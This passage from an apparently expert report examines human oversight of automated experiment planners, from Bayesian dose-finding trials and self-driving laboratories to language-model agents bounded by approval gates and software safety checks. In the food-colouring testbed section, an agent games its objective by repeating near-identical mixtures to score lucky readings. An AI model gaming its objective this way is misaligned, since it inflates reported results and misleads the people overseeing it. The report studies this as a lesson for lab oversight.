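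Results from published trials look reassuring overall. Cytel's *Bayesian Trial Designs are Safe, Efficient & Flexible* summarises a review of 53 trials from 2003 to 2013 that used the continual reassessment method. On average, 18% of patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, and 74% received treatment at or near the maximum tolerated dose. Cytel sells trial-design software, and one of the review's two authors helped invent the method. The figures also reflect the combined effect of the model and the committees, so they can't show how either would have performed alone.

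Many doctors don't know that they may overrule the model. *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (2024) lists the fear of losing this power as one reason the 3 + 3 design remains the most popular. Wheeler and colleagues cite a count of 1,712 trials published between 2008 and 2014, of which only 5.4% used a model-based design.

### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 draft, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, lists the continual reassessment method and Bayesian logistic regression among the designs for finding the maximum tolerated dose in cancer trials. It also suggests that, for modern targeted drugs, another way of choosing the dose may be better than taking the highest tolerable one. If the maximum tolerated dose is the wrong target, a trial can select the wrong dose even with an accurate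 model and a careful committee.

The non-binding draft mainly concerns trials meant to prove that a drug works, so its section on dose-finding is short. Its general advice, which is still relevant to phase I, is that sponsors should fix and justify the prior in the protocol and use simulations to see what happens if the data contradict it. The FDA notes that the prior matters more when a trial is small, as phase I trials are.

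The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) discusses the draft alongside E20, another draft from the international body that harmonises drug rules. E20 supports Bayesian methods in adaptive trials, but for the later, confirmatory stage.

### What a laboratory could copy

In dose-finding trials, people review the model's recommendation every round and can override it. This arrangement is simple enough that a laboratory could adopt it almost unchanged. Because people review every round, the trials can also use a model that doesn't record when people reject its recommendations.

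Fixed rules would also transfer to chemistry, such as a limit on how far a feed rate may rise in one step or a ban on any increase after an alarm. Researchers could also simulate a campaign in which every setting is dangerous, to see how often the planner would stop. The numerical limits would not transfer, because a 25% chance of overdose may be acceptable to a patient with advanced cancer who has agreed to the risk and has a doctor watching, but no chemist should accept a 25% chance of rupturing a vessel.

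Some of the human control works only because the design space is simple. With one drug, a higher dose is never less toxic, so everyone knows which direction is dangerous and which dose comes next. With two drugs, the order of toxicity becomes uncertain, and a reaction with eight variables and a choice of solvents has no obvious next step. Clinicians can read through 64 possible sequences of outcomes, but a laboratory that measures yield on a continuous scale can't list its outcomes this way.

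Holding a full meeting for each decision is also practical only when trials are slow. AGILE planned for 30 patients in groups of six, which meant about five decisions, each at least a week apart. A robot that finishes a run every 20 minutes would need 72 decisions a day. A laboratory could instead let the planner work within an approved range of temperatures or pressures and hold a meeting before the campaign enters a new one.

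## How do people check the measurements and the course of a campaign?

The safety committee in the rViscumin trial chose doses and also reclassified a recorded toxicity. The reclassification affected every later recommendation. Laboratories face a similar decision whenever an instrument gives an odd reading. A planner treats each result as correct apart from random noise, so one faulty reading can lead it to choose the wrong conditions for later experiments.

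### How one bad reading spreads

In the temperature example from the start of the report, the chemists expected a yield of 50 ± 10% at every temperature and then measured 70% at 80 °C. Suppose somebody had mixed up two vials and recorded 40% instead. The table compares three possible next runs, scored by the upper confidence bound with $\kappa=2$.

| Next run | Prediction after a reading of 70% | Score | Prediction after a reading of 40% | Score |
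|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 69 ± 2 | 73 | 40 ± 2 | 44 |
| 90 °C | 62 ± 8 | **78** | 44 ± 8 | 60 |
| 110 °C | 50 ± 10 | 70 | 50 ± 10 | **70** |

Given the correct reading, the planner moves to 90 °C, next to the good result, but given the wrong one it jumps to 110 °C. The uncertainties are the same in both cases.

The mistake also tends to last, because the planner stops choosing the temperatures where another run would reveal it. If the chemists repeat the run at 80 °C and get 70%, the model averages the two readings and predicts 55 ± 1.4%, which matches neither. Deleting the bad reading restores the prediction to 69 ± 2%.

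A falsely high reading usually does less damage than a falsely low one, because the planner returns to the same settings and the next few runs there contradict it. But if the fault recurs at those settings, every new run seems to confirm the false reading.

### Asking a person whether the sample is any good

In *More trustworthy Bayesian optimization of materials properties by adding humans*, Tiihonen, Filstroff and colleagues (2022) studied a recurring fault of this kind. They wanted to find a perovskite, a type of crystal used in experimental solar cells, that withstands heat, humidity and light. Perovskite films turn from dark to yellow as they degrade, so the planner varied the proportions of three ingredients to minimise the total colour change during an ageing test of almost five days.

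Two regions of the design space seemed to give stable films. The films in Region A were stable. In Region B, many films had separated into different crystal phases before the test began, and some were already yellow. These films scored almost as well as the stable ones because they changed colour very little during the test.

An experienced scientist can often spot such a film by eye, but inspecting every sample would slow an automated laboratory. Tiihonen and colleagues therefore request a person's opinion only on some samples:

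1. The planner picks the next composition as usual.
2. The program checks whether anybody has already graded a film within 0.1 of that composition, on a scale where each ingredient's share runs from 0 to 1. It also checks whether the predicted stability changes steeply there, meaning by more than $0.1\,\sigma/\ell$ per unit of composition, where $\sigma$ and $\ell$ are the surrogate model's standard deviation and length-scale.
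3. If there is no nearby grade and the slope is steep, the program requests a grade from 0 (good) to 3 (poor).
4. A second Gaussian process uses all the grades so far to predict a grade $q(x)$ for every composition.
5. In later rounds, the planner multiplies each acquisition score by the estimated probability of getting a good film,
$$P(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(q(x)-1.5)/0.1}}.$$

A composition with a predicted grade of 1 keeps 99% of its score, while one with a predicted grade of 2 keeps less than 1%. The planner can still sample a suspect region if its predicted results are good enough. The experiments continue while grades are pending, and the grades take effect whenever they arrive.

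Tiihonen and colleagues also keep poor films in the stability data, partly so that researchers can find compositions worth retrying with better preparation. The best stability reading in a campaign may therefore come from a poor film, so whoever chooses the final recipe needs to consult both models.

#### What the simulations found

Tiihonen and colleagues simulated 25 campaigns of 100 rounds for each method. The ordinary planner often ended up in Region B. With occasional grades, the search got closer to Region A in 15 rounds than the ordinary planner did in 100, and the simulated person saw only about 5% of the samples. Grading every sample added little. All the methods performed about equally well on the usual measure, the best value found in a campaign, including the one that kept recommending bad films.

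The researchers made no new films for this study and took stability readings from a model fitted to 112 films from an earlier experiment. One of them graded photographs of 56 of those films without knowing their compositions, and a model fitted to the grades was used to answer the program's questions. The grades matched thermodynamic calculations about which region will separate into phases, so they probably reflect a real defect.

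The simulated person was more consistent than a real one would be. It gave the same answer every time for a given composition, while two real films with the same composition looked different and received different grades. In a laboratory, one unrepresentative film could have a large effect, because the program doesn't request another grade within 0.1 of the first.

### When a person produces part of the measurement

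In CAMEO, a system for exploring new materials, an expert contributes to the data in every cycle. Kusne, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *On-the-fly closed-loop materials discovery via Bayesian active learning*, used it at a synchrotron, a facility that produces intense X-rays. They searched a wafer carrying 177 mixtures of germanium, antimony and tellurium for the one whose optical band gap differs most between its glassy and crystalline states, a difference that would make it useful for optical memory.

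CAMEO first builds a phase map, a chart of which crystal structures form at which compositions, because the best properties often occur at the boundaries between phases. Each cycle takes 20 to 25 minutes:

1. The algorithm picks a mixture.
2. The X-ray beam measures its crystal structure. Meanwhile, the expert works out the band-gap difference from optical data that the researchers recorded beforehand.
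3. The algorithm updates the phase map. Once the map is 80% converged, it starts searching for the best mixture, concentrating on the most promising phase and its boundaries.

CAMEO found the best mixture in 19 cycles, or about 10 hours, whereas measuring the whole wafer would have taken more than 90 hours. The mixture's band-gap difference was 0.76 electronvolts, about three times that of a standard memory material.

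The expert also sees the possible phase maps ranked by likelihood and can offer guidance. Kusne and colleagues compared CAMEO with other algorithms, so the result doesn't show how much this guidance helps. The expert's optical analysis also needs checking, because a mistake in it would misdirect the search as a faulty instrument would.

Some later phase-mapping systems, such as the droplet-mapping platform mentioned at the start of the report, run with no people in the cycle. The platform doesn't have to wait for an expert, but nobody reviews its image analysis while it is running.

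### Adjusting the search policy

An automated microscope can measure points faster than a person can approve them. Liu, Ziatdinov and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and human intervention in autonomous scanning probe microscopy*, propose that people set the search policy and let the algorithm pick each point. A scanning probe microscope examines a surface with a fine tip. Here, it first images the whole surface, then measures point by point how the material responds to a changing voltage. The response forms a loop when plotted against voltage, and a model learns to predict a feature of the loop, such as its area, from the patch of image around each point.

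People can follow the search by watching the model's average uncertainty, which the program can plot after every step. If the uncertainty stops falling or its trend changes, the operator can switch to another acquisition function, change the balance between exploration and exploitation, or add some random points. When the search used expected improvement, the uncertainty curve had a clear bend, which Liu and colleagues think marks the discovery of a new type of behaviour.

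They also test whether points chosen to learn about one feature would have been useful for another. The microscope saves the whole loop at each point, so an operator studying its area can later analyse its height. If the two features are closely related, the existing points will still be useful when the objective changes.

Liu and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment to compare different searches of the same sample. They expect the method to work on a live microscope. However, falling uncertainty is weak evidence that the measurements are sound, because a wrong reading can lower it as much as a correct one.

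### Software that prompts the researchers

Someone has to watch the curve to notice a bend in it. The "AI advisor" mentioned in the discussion of handovers automates the watching for Polybot, a self-driving laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory. When performance declines, it prompts the researchers to consider switching strategy or refining the design space. This reverses the usual roles, because the software advises and people decide. The software doesn't yet learn from the researchers' responses.

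The researchers used it to develop a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons. The University of Chicago's *‘AI advisor’ helps scientists steer autonomous labs* reports that mixed conduction was 150% higher than in polymers from the previous leading technique. The campaign also revealed two factors behind the improvement. Because the figure compares new polymers with older ones, researchers would have to compare Polybot campaigns with and without the prompts to find out how much the prompts contributed.

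A decline in performance is also an imperfect warning sign. A few poor results are normal when the planner is exploring. A search stuck in a false optimum such as Region B might never trigger a prompt, because its readings look excellent.

### Changing or stopping a running campaign

Some changes, such as raising $\kappa$ or narrowing the temperature range, leave all the existing data usable, and the planner can rank the remaining candidates using the same model. Changing the objective is harder. A laboratory that saved only the yield of each reaction would have to repeat runs to search for purity later, but researchers can reanalyze the microscope's complete loops.

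Rejecting a reading needs more care, because people may be quicker to doubt results they dislike. The laboratory should keep the original value and record who rejected it and why, so that someone else can reverse the decision. Ideally, it would also decide beforehand what counts as a faulty sample.

Stopping rules rely on the same measurements as planners, so they can fail for the same reason. In the perovskite simulations, a rule that ended the search when the best stability reading levelled off could have stopped it in Region B. In one well-known self-driving laboratory, the decision to stop depended on software that identified what the laboratory had made, and chemists disputed the software's conclusions.

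### The A-Lab's claim

The A-Lab, run by researchers in Berkeley, California, mixes powders, heats them and analyses the products with little human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Models trained on published recipes proposed the first attempts. If those failed, an algorithm based on reaction energies proposed others. The algorithm uses earlier results to choose new experiments, as the Bayesian optimisers described above do, but it isn't one of them.

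The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays at characteristic angles and produces a pattern of peaks. The amended version of the paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describes the analysis in detail:

1. For each target, the researchers train a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds that share its elements. The target's pattern comes from a computed structure, because the software has no measured one to learn from.
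2. After an experiment, 100 versions of the network, each with half its connections switched off at random, vote on which compounds the sample contains.
3. A second program adjusts a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern matches the measured one, a procedure known as Rietveld refinement. This gives each compound's share of the sample by weight.
4. If the target makes up more than half of the sample, the laboratory stops working on it. Otherwise, it tries another recipe until it runs out.

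If the software wrongly identified the target as the main product, the laboratory would stop looking for a recipe that worked. When the automated refinement fitted poorly, people analysed the pattern by hand and sometimes replaced the computed structure with a disordered version, in which different metals share the same positions at random.

### What the critics found

Disorder was central to the dispute. The computed structures give every element its own positions, but similar metals in real oxides often share positions, and the disordered compound may already be known. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 41 compounds, plus two that the Berkeley team had made by regrinding and reheating samples by hand, and concluded that none of the 43 was new.

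They classed 36 of the 43 as claimed successes and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence that the metals were ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| A fit too poor to identify the product | 18 |
| A different structure in the fit from the one predicted | 8 |
| Correct identification of a compound already on record | 3 |

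In some cases, the pattern was evidence against the prediction. For one oxide of magnesium, manganese and nickel, the predicted ordering would make a certain peak 59% as high as the tallest one, compared with 33% in the known disordered compound. The measured peak was much lower than 59%.

In other cases, diffraction could hardly show whether a compound was new. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so a compound of lead, tin and antimony gives nearly the same pattern whether or not the tin and antimony are ordered. Chemists had already reported the disordered version in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues argue that nobody should infer a new compound when known ones explain the pattern adequately.

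They had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and don't claim that their own fits are definitive. They conclude more broadly that automated Rietveld refinement isn't yet reliable.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied to an early version of the criticism in December 2023. According to Chemistry World, he provided more data that he argued confirmed the compounds. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* also quotes him conceding that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples".

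The formal correction came in January 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, report that they re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and that reviewers checked the new analysis. The count changed in two steps:

| | Successes | Targets | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 41 | 58 | 71% |
| After removing a compound mistakenly included in the training data | 40 | 57 | 70% |
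| After excluding four inconclusive results | 36 | 57 | 63% |

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the corrected count of 36 out of 57, while *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*, another review, gives the original 41 out of 58. In their critique, Leeman and colleagues examined a different set of 36 successes, which includes the two compounds made with manual help and leaves out seven whose samples contained less than 50% of the target.

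The correction also narrowed the claim of novelty. Szymanski and colleagues explain that they meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science, and they removed the word "novel" from the title. In the amended paper, they acknowledge earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets, and they count a partially disordered version of a target as a success. Many of the 36 could therefore be known disordered compounds, as the critics argue. The corrected figure is better evidence that the A-Lab can make a requested compound than that it can discover a new one.

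Szymanski and colleagues now report that none of the 36 patterns fits satisfactorily unless the model includes the target. They also acknowledge that many samples contain substantial by-products. The manual analysis came too late to influence any of the A-Lab's decisions.

A crystallographer might have had time to check the results earlier. The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, about 21 a day, but it reported success on only 40 of the 57 targets. Reviewing one pattern per target before the laboratory stopped work on that target would have meant two or three checks a day. For the four inconclusive compounds, the reviewer could have requested another kind of measurement, such as electron microscopy, while the samples were still at hand.

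## What should a person approve when a language-model agent runs the laboratory?

People wrote the software that chose the A-Lab's recipes and assessed its products. A language-model agent can write such software itself. An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and carries it out with tools, such as a Python interpreter or an instrument's control interface. Given a goal in plain English, it can define the design space, set up the planner, write the protocol and send it to a robot.

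With an ordinary planner, people define the design space and the objective, so even an odd proposal is an experiment they have allowed. An agent can also get the objective, the code or the limits wrong, and that mistake affects every later run. Someone who reviews proposed experiments one at a time may never notice it.

### From advising the planner to running it

In the most limited arrangement, the language model takes over the adviser's role. Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)*, start with a written description of the experiment, from which a language model proposes five initial runs. An ordinary planner then takes over. The program calls the language model again only when the search stalls, meaning that several runs in a row have failed to raise the best result by 5%. Its role then depends on the surrogate model's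 average uncertainty, as a share of the highest uncertainty recorded so far:

- Above 50%, the language model proposes experiments of its own.
- Between 30% and 50%, the planner offers five candidates and the language model picks two.
- Below 30%, the planner continues alone.

BORA also adjusts how often it requests advice. Advice that produces a new record scores 1, and any other advice scores 0.5 or less. The average of the last three scores determines how long the next stall must last before the program requests advice again. With ten variables, the program first waits for seven disappointing runs. If the advice then gives a yield of zero, the wait increases to 12 such runs.

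On six test problems with a budget of 105 experiments, BORA consistently had lower cumulative regret than HypBO, the earlier method from the same group. Its advantage over ColaBO wasn't statistically significant. All the problems were formulas, simulations or existing datasets. A language model also supplied most of the "expert" beliefs for HypBO and ColaBO, so the results don't show that BORA gives better advice than a chemist.

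People still define BORA's design space, but they cannot overrule the language model during a campaign. Cissé and colleagues mention that option only as a future addition. The trust score depends only on results, so a hazardous suggestion that gave a high yield would make the program ask the language model for advice more often.

*La Agente Óptima* gives agents control of the whole campaign. A user describes the goal, and a coordinating agent passes the job to a specialist agent, which writes a Python program to run the campaign. The program runs an ordinary Bayesian optimisation cycle and returns control to the coordinating agent when something needs interpretation, so the Bayesian planner still chooses most of the experiments.

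There are good reasons to keep a planner. In the catalysis campaign mentioned earlier, the agent chose experiments much faster than people did, but it concentrated on a narrow set of formulations and made errors that only human inspection caught. The experts found a catalyst that was more active on average. *La Agente Óptima* also cites a study in which researchers randomly shuffled the measured results before showing them to agents. The agents performed about as well as they did with the unshuffled results, which suggests that they relied more on knowledge from training than on the data.

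### Approving the objective and the stopping rule

*A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent with a Bayesian planner on a harmless task. A robot mixed water with red, yellow and blue food colouring to match a target's absorbance at three wavelengths. Each method ran one campaign of 48 mixtures for each of three targets, without human intervention. The table shows how many mixtures each method needed to match the target within the instrument's stated error.

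| Target | Bayesian planner | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 |
| 3 | Not within 48 | 11 |

Each cell had only one campaign, so luck may explain part of the difference. The planner also had to start with 12 random mixtures, whereas the agent started with five deliberate ones: equal parts of all the liquids, then each liquid alone.

The agent's later behaviour matters more for oversight. Once it had concluded that the remaining error was measurement noise, it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures to get a better score from a lucky reading. For target 3, it even ran simulations to work out how to exploit lucky readings, although this didn't reduce the error. Anyone approving the mixtures one by one would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was in the campaign's rules, which rewarded the best single reading and continued the campaign to 48 mixtures regardless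 of the results. Before the campaign began, a reviewer could have prevented this by requiring the agent to average repeated readings and stop once the average matched the target.

An agent may also write the objective. In a five-day campaign described in *La Agente Óptima*, the operator asked for a high yield under "greener" conditions without defining "greener". The agent devised a score out of 100 that penalised larger amounts of catalyst and reagents and a higher dose of light. The researchers found the score similar to those operators had designed for earlier campaigns.

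The green score was sensibly defined, but it measured how much the reaction used, not how toxic the ingredients were. When the operator later asked for yield alone, the best yield rose from 48.5% to 58.8%, while the green score of the best-yielding conditions fell from 82.5 to 74.4. Whether that is a good trade depends on the weights in the score, which are a matter of judgement. A person should therefore approve the score's formula before the planner starts optimising for it.

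### Approving the code and the physical setup

Another campaign in *La Agente Óptima* shows how a mistake can get past someone who approves small steps. The agent had to find a mixture of ethanol and a detergent whose droplets had a contact angle of 65°, give or take 1°. The contact angle is the angle at which a droplet's edge meets the surface, and it is smaller when the liquid spreads more. The operator asked the agent to work in small steps and get explicit approval for each one.

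The campaign program recorded every failed run as an angle of 180°, the worst possible result. When the planner suggested 60% ethanol, which the equipment couldn't prepare, the program recorded 180°, and the next eight suggestions stayed below 20% ethanol. Later, two measurements at 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best results so far, failed because a backlight had shifted slightly and the image software couldn't trace the droplet. The program recorded 180° again, which pushed the search away from its most promising region.

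The experimentalist traced the problem to the backlight, but nobody told the agent. When the agent reviewed the results, it identified the 180° rule as a mistake and proposed that the program retry up to twice, then treat the result as missing. The operator approved the change. The best angle eventually fell from 71.4° to 67.8°, and the agent concluded that these two ingredients probably couldn't reach 65°.

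Approving each increment didn't prevent the error because the error was in the rule for recording failures, not in any proposed mixture. A reviewer could have found it before the first run by giving the program a failed measurement and checking what it recorded.

The software of the flow-chemistry platform in the five-day campaign rejects conditions that the equipment can't produce, but a technician still has to certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry begins. Software can also correct people's mistakes. The operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0% to 100%, but the installed lamps had only five settings. The agent noticed the discrepancy from the equipment's description and used the five real settings.

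### How one request reaches the instrument

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, November 2026) describes an agent that a researcher authorises once per campaign. The researchers tested six oxidising systems, at four amounts each, to find which produced the most azo dye. They prepared these 24 reactions and four controls by hand. The agent then chose which samples to inject into an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass.

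A request to inject one sample goes through these steps:

1. The agent drafts the campaign's limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the samples it may use. The researcher approves or rejects them.
2. The researcher separately switches on "agent execution".
3. The agent picks a sample and submits a request.
4. Software checks the request against the approved limits, the execution switch and the emergency stop.
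5. The laboratory's server confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the project, and opens a measurement record.
6. A service on the instrument's computer checks that the method is on an approved list, that the queue has room and that nobody else is using the instrument.
7. The instrument runs the sample. A background program detects the finished file and wakes the agent, which analyses the result and picks another sample or ends the campaign.

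The process waits for a person's approval only at the first two steps. After that, the software either passes a request or rejects it with a reason. It records every tool call with its inputs and result so people can later reconstruct what the agent did.

The researcher can also press an emergency stop, which blocks further requests and keeps the agent from resuming until somebody releases the stop. It doesn't interrupt an injection already in progress, so it can't replace an interlock that cuts power or heat.

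### What the dye screen showed

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them. One refusal enforced human authority, because the agent had requested an injection before the researcher switched on execution. The others stopped repeated requests, duplicate campaigns, conflicts over the instrument and an overfull queue. During one stretch of almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

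The best sample used the largest amount of potassium permanganate and gave about 30% of the theoretical yield. Each of the other five oxidising systems produced less than a tenth as much dye. Three organic chemists judged the agent's identification of the dye plausible, and a reference sample confirmed it.

The researcher had asked for every sample to be measured, so the campaign couldn't show whether the agent chose well. Liu and colleagues tested the agent's choices by replaying the stored data, with a simulated instrument that returned a sample's data file only after the agent selected it. Across 23 replays with different injection limits, the agent typically reached the best sample at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It identified the best sample in two of three replays limited to four injections and in every replay that allowed eight or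 more.

Random order is an easy standard to beat. The best sample contained the largest amount of its oxidant, so a chemist who first tested the largest amount of each oxidant would have found it within six injections. I chose that rule with hindsight, but it is an obvious one to try first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the agent with fixed schedules or Bayesian optimisation.

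The approved injection limit also affected how the agent searched. In the one replay that allowed 28 injections, enough for every sample, the agent worked through the plate in order and didn't reach the best sample until injection 21. A person who approves a high limit as a precaution may therefore slow the search.

### What the authorisation didn't cover

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record and bypassed the approval step. The change was intentional and caused no harm, but an approved limit offers little protection if someone can change it without another approval. The limit also didn't count 11 single injections that the agent had submitted before the researcher approved the campaign.

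Nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested whether the system can pause when a predefined problem occurs, wait for a person to decide whether to resume or abort, and follow that decision.

The most important gap is that the checks don't assess chemical hazards. They test whether a request fits the approved method, volume and sample list, so a dangerous experiment that met those conditions would pass. This was tolerable here because chemists had reviewed the screen and mixed the reactions themselves. The agent could only measure existing samples, and a poor choice wasted an injection. If it could also order new reactions, the same checks would be far too weak. Liu and colleagues suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent to assess the hazards before anyone approves the limits.

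### Operating limits that software can check

*Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes checks on the physical hazards themselves. People write each limit as a function of the laboratory's state that must not rise above zero. For the reactor that must stay below 120 °C, the function would be the temperature minus 120. Every action the agent requests then passes through six phases:

1. The system logs the request and the reasoning behind it.
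2. It reserves the equipment and records the current sensor readings.
3. It simulates the action.
4. It checks the whole simulated course against the limits, including the moments between start and finish.
5. If the action passes, the equipment carries it out under continuous monitoring.
6. The system confirms that the result matches the request.

In the paper's example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would spike to 300 °C, so the system rejects the plan. The agent then suggests adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, and the system accepts.

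Unlike SafeOpt, a further mechanism, the control barrier function, acts while the reaction is running. Let $h$ be the remaining safety margin, here 120 °C minus the current temperature. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge-\gamma h,$$

which means that the margin may shrink only in proportion to its size. If $\gamma$ is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by 2 °C per minute at 100 °C, by 0.5 °C per minute at 115 °C, and not at all at 120 °C. If the agent's command would break the rule, the controller makes the smallest change that satisfies it.

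These checks depend on the accuracy of the simulation and the sensors. A simulation can predict a temperature spike only if it includes a good estimate of the heat the reaction releases, and that estimate is least reliable for unfamiliar chemistry. *Safe-SDL* recommends conservative assumptions in such cases. It leaves its deployment results to later versions, and its catalyst example uses a timeline rather than reactor data. The evidence for the dye-screening system is stronger because its checks blocked real requests on a real instrument, but *Safe-SDL* addresses more serious hazards.

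### Every experiment, only exceptions, or the limits once?

Approving every experiment makes the most sense when the agent writes a new protocol each time, because a chemist can object to a hazard that nobody thought to include in limits written beforehand. Waiting for approval matters little when runs are slow, but in the food-colouring test a mixture took about four and a half minutes, so a five-minute review of each one would have more than doubled the campaign's length. A person who has approved 40 harmless mixtures may also stop reading them carefully, and even a careful reviewer can miss a bad proposal.

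If people approve only exceptions, they can save their attention for the cases that need it. *Safe-SDL* describes laboratories that run alone within set limits and call a person when an operation nears a limit or is unlike any before it. But the software has to recognise the exception. When the backlight shifted in the droplet campaign, the program treated the failed measurement as a bad result and carried on. A laboratory can reduce this risk by explicitly listing some exceptions, such as any failed measurement or the first use of a chemical.

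A person can approve the campaign's limits once, before it starts, and the software then checks every request against them. This lets people think about hazards without keeping a robot waiting. It suits campaigns like the dye screen, where the runs are all alike and people know the worst that can happen. It is a poor fit for an agent that can change the protocol, because the people who approved the limits may not have anticipated what the agent writes.

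A laboratory can combine these approaches. It could approve the objective, code, list of materials and safety limits before the campaign, and let routine runs proceed within them. A person would then approve any protocol that introduces a new chemical or operation, and any change to anything already approved.

*Safe-SDL* also suggests giving a system more independence after it has completed a number of operations without an incident, typically hundreds. But 300 runs without an incident are still consistent with a true accident rate of up to about 1%, which a laboratory might accept for minor accidents such as spilled dye, but not for severe ones such as an explosion.

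### Misuse, responsibility and the law

An agent that can help make a medicine might also help make a poison, a problem known as dual use. *Safe-SDL* recommends filtering the agent's plans and allowing the equipment to use only approved materials. The restriction on materials doesn't depend on the language model, so it still works if someone tricks the model into ignoring its safety training. The paper cites ChemCrow, a chemistry agent that checks requests against lists of controlled chemicals and weapons precursors.

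Permitted ingredients can combine into something harmful that isn't on any list. It also matters who approves the work. In the dye-screening system, the researcher who gives the agent its goal can also approve the campaign. That guards against the agent's mistakes but not against a researcher with bad intentions, so someone else should approve additions to the materials list and any work with dangerous substances.

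*Safe-SDL* makes scientists responsible for the purpose of the research, safety engineers for the limits, and equipment suppliers for reliable execution. The faulty 180° rule doesn't clearly fall under any of these roles, because an agent wrote the code, the equipment did what the code specified, and no safety limit was involved. One solution is to require a named person to approve the campaign code and to store that approval in the audit record.

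European law is unlikely to require any of these approvals for a typical research agent. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It also exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. An agent that a university builds for its own experiments would probably be exempt. A commercial agent sold to both research laboratories and factories probably wouldn't qualify for this exemption.

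Even without the research exemption, planning experiments isn't among the high-risk uses the AI Act lists, which include hiring, education and law enforcement. An agent could still count as high-risk if it served as a safety component in certain regulated products. The exemption applies only to the AI Act, so the laboratory still has to follow rules on workplace safety and hazardous chemicals, whether a person or an agent chose the experiment.

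## Can reviewers tell a bad proposal from a good one?

An approval gate, where the process waits until a person authorises the next step, only helps if that person refuses the right experiments. They may have very little time to decide. NC State's press release *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports that PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory that makes light-emitting crystals in tiny droplets, ran 120 experiments in one 12-hour campaign, or one every six minutes. The abstract of the scientific paper doesn't give a pace.

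At 10 experiments an hour, a robot finishes 1,000 experiments in 100 hours, or just over four days. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each proposal would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that the A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. If a rack jams overnight, a sleeping graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. But these alerts are for breakdowns, so a hazardous proposal that runs smoothly wouldn't trigger one.

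### What a competent reviewer misses

Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 proposals are hazardous, and that a reviewer stops 80% of the hazardous ones and 5% of the rest. The reviewer stops 8 hazardous experiments and lets 2 run, but also stops about 50 harmless ones. Only 8 of about 58 refusals, or 14%, are justified, because harmless proposals outnumber hazardous ones by 99 to 1.

When colleagues see that six in seven refusals were needless, they may press the reviewer to refuse less. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, treats a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case and the threshold at which the person acts as separate quantities. The table holds the reviewer's ability fixed and varies only the threshold, using the theory's usual assumption of two normal distributions with equal spread.

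| When the reviewer refuses | Hazardous experiments stopped, out of 10 | Harmless experiments stopped, out of 990 | Refusals that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when nearly certain | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |
| As in the example | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| Whenever in doubt | 9.5 | 198 | 5% |

Moving from the middle row of the table to the bottom one adds about 100 needless refusals for each extra hazard stopped. That is worthwhile if the hazard is an explosion, but not if it is a spilled vial of dye. A laboratory therefore can't judge a reviewer by the share of refusals that were justified, which is highest for the most lenient reviewer in the table.

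### Reviewing only the flagged proposals

Software can reduce the workload by sending the reviewer only suspicious proposals. Suppose it flags 9 of the 10 hazardous proposals and a tenth of the harmless ones. The reviewer now has 108 proposals to read, which takes 9 hours at five minutes each. If the reviewer's error rates stay the same, the results are:

| | Proposals read | Hazardous experiments that run | Harmless experiments stopped | Refusals that are justified |
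|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer reads everything | 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 14% |
| Software flags 9 of 10 hazards | 108 | 2.8 | 5 | 59% |
| Software flags 7 of 10 hazards | 106 | 4.4 | 5 | 53% |

Needless refusals fall by 90%, but more of the hazardous experiments go ahead, because the reviewer never sees the ones the software misses. If the software flags nine hazards, the reviewer would have to recognise 89% of them to match the original result, which seems achievable with far fewer proposals to read. If it flags only seven, even a perfect reviewer would let three hazards through.

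The reviewer's record barely shows this. When the software misses three hazards instead of one, the share of refusals that are justified falls only from 59% to 53%. Reviewers can find the missed hazards only by checking some of the proposals that the software didn't flag. Approving a campaign's limits once, as Liu and colleagues did for the dye screen, reduces the workload further but has the same weakness if the limits leave out a hazard.

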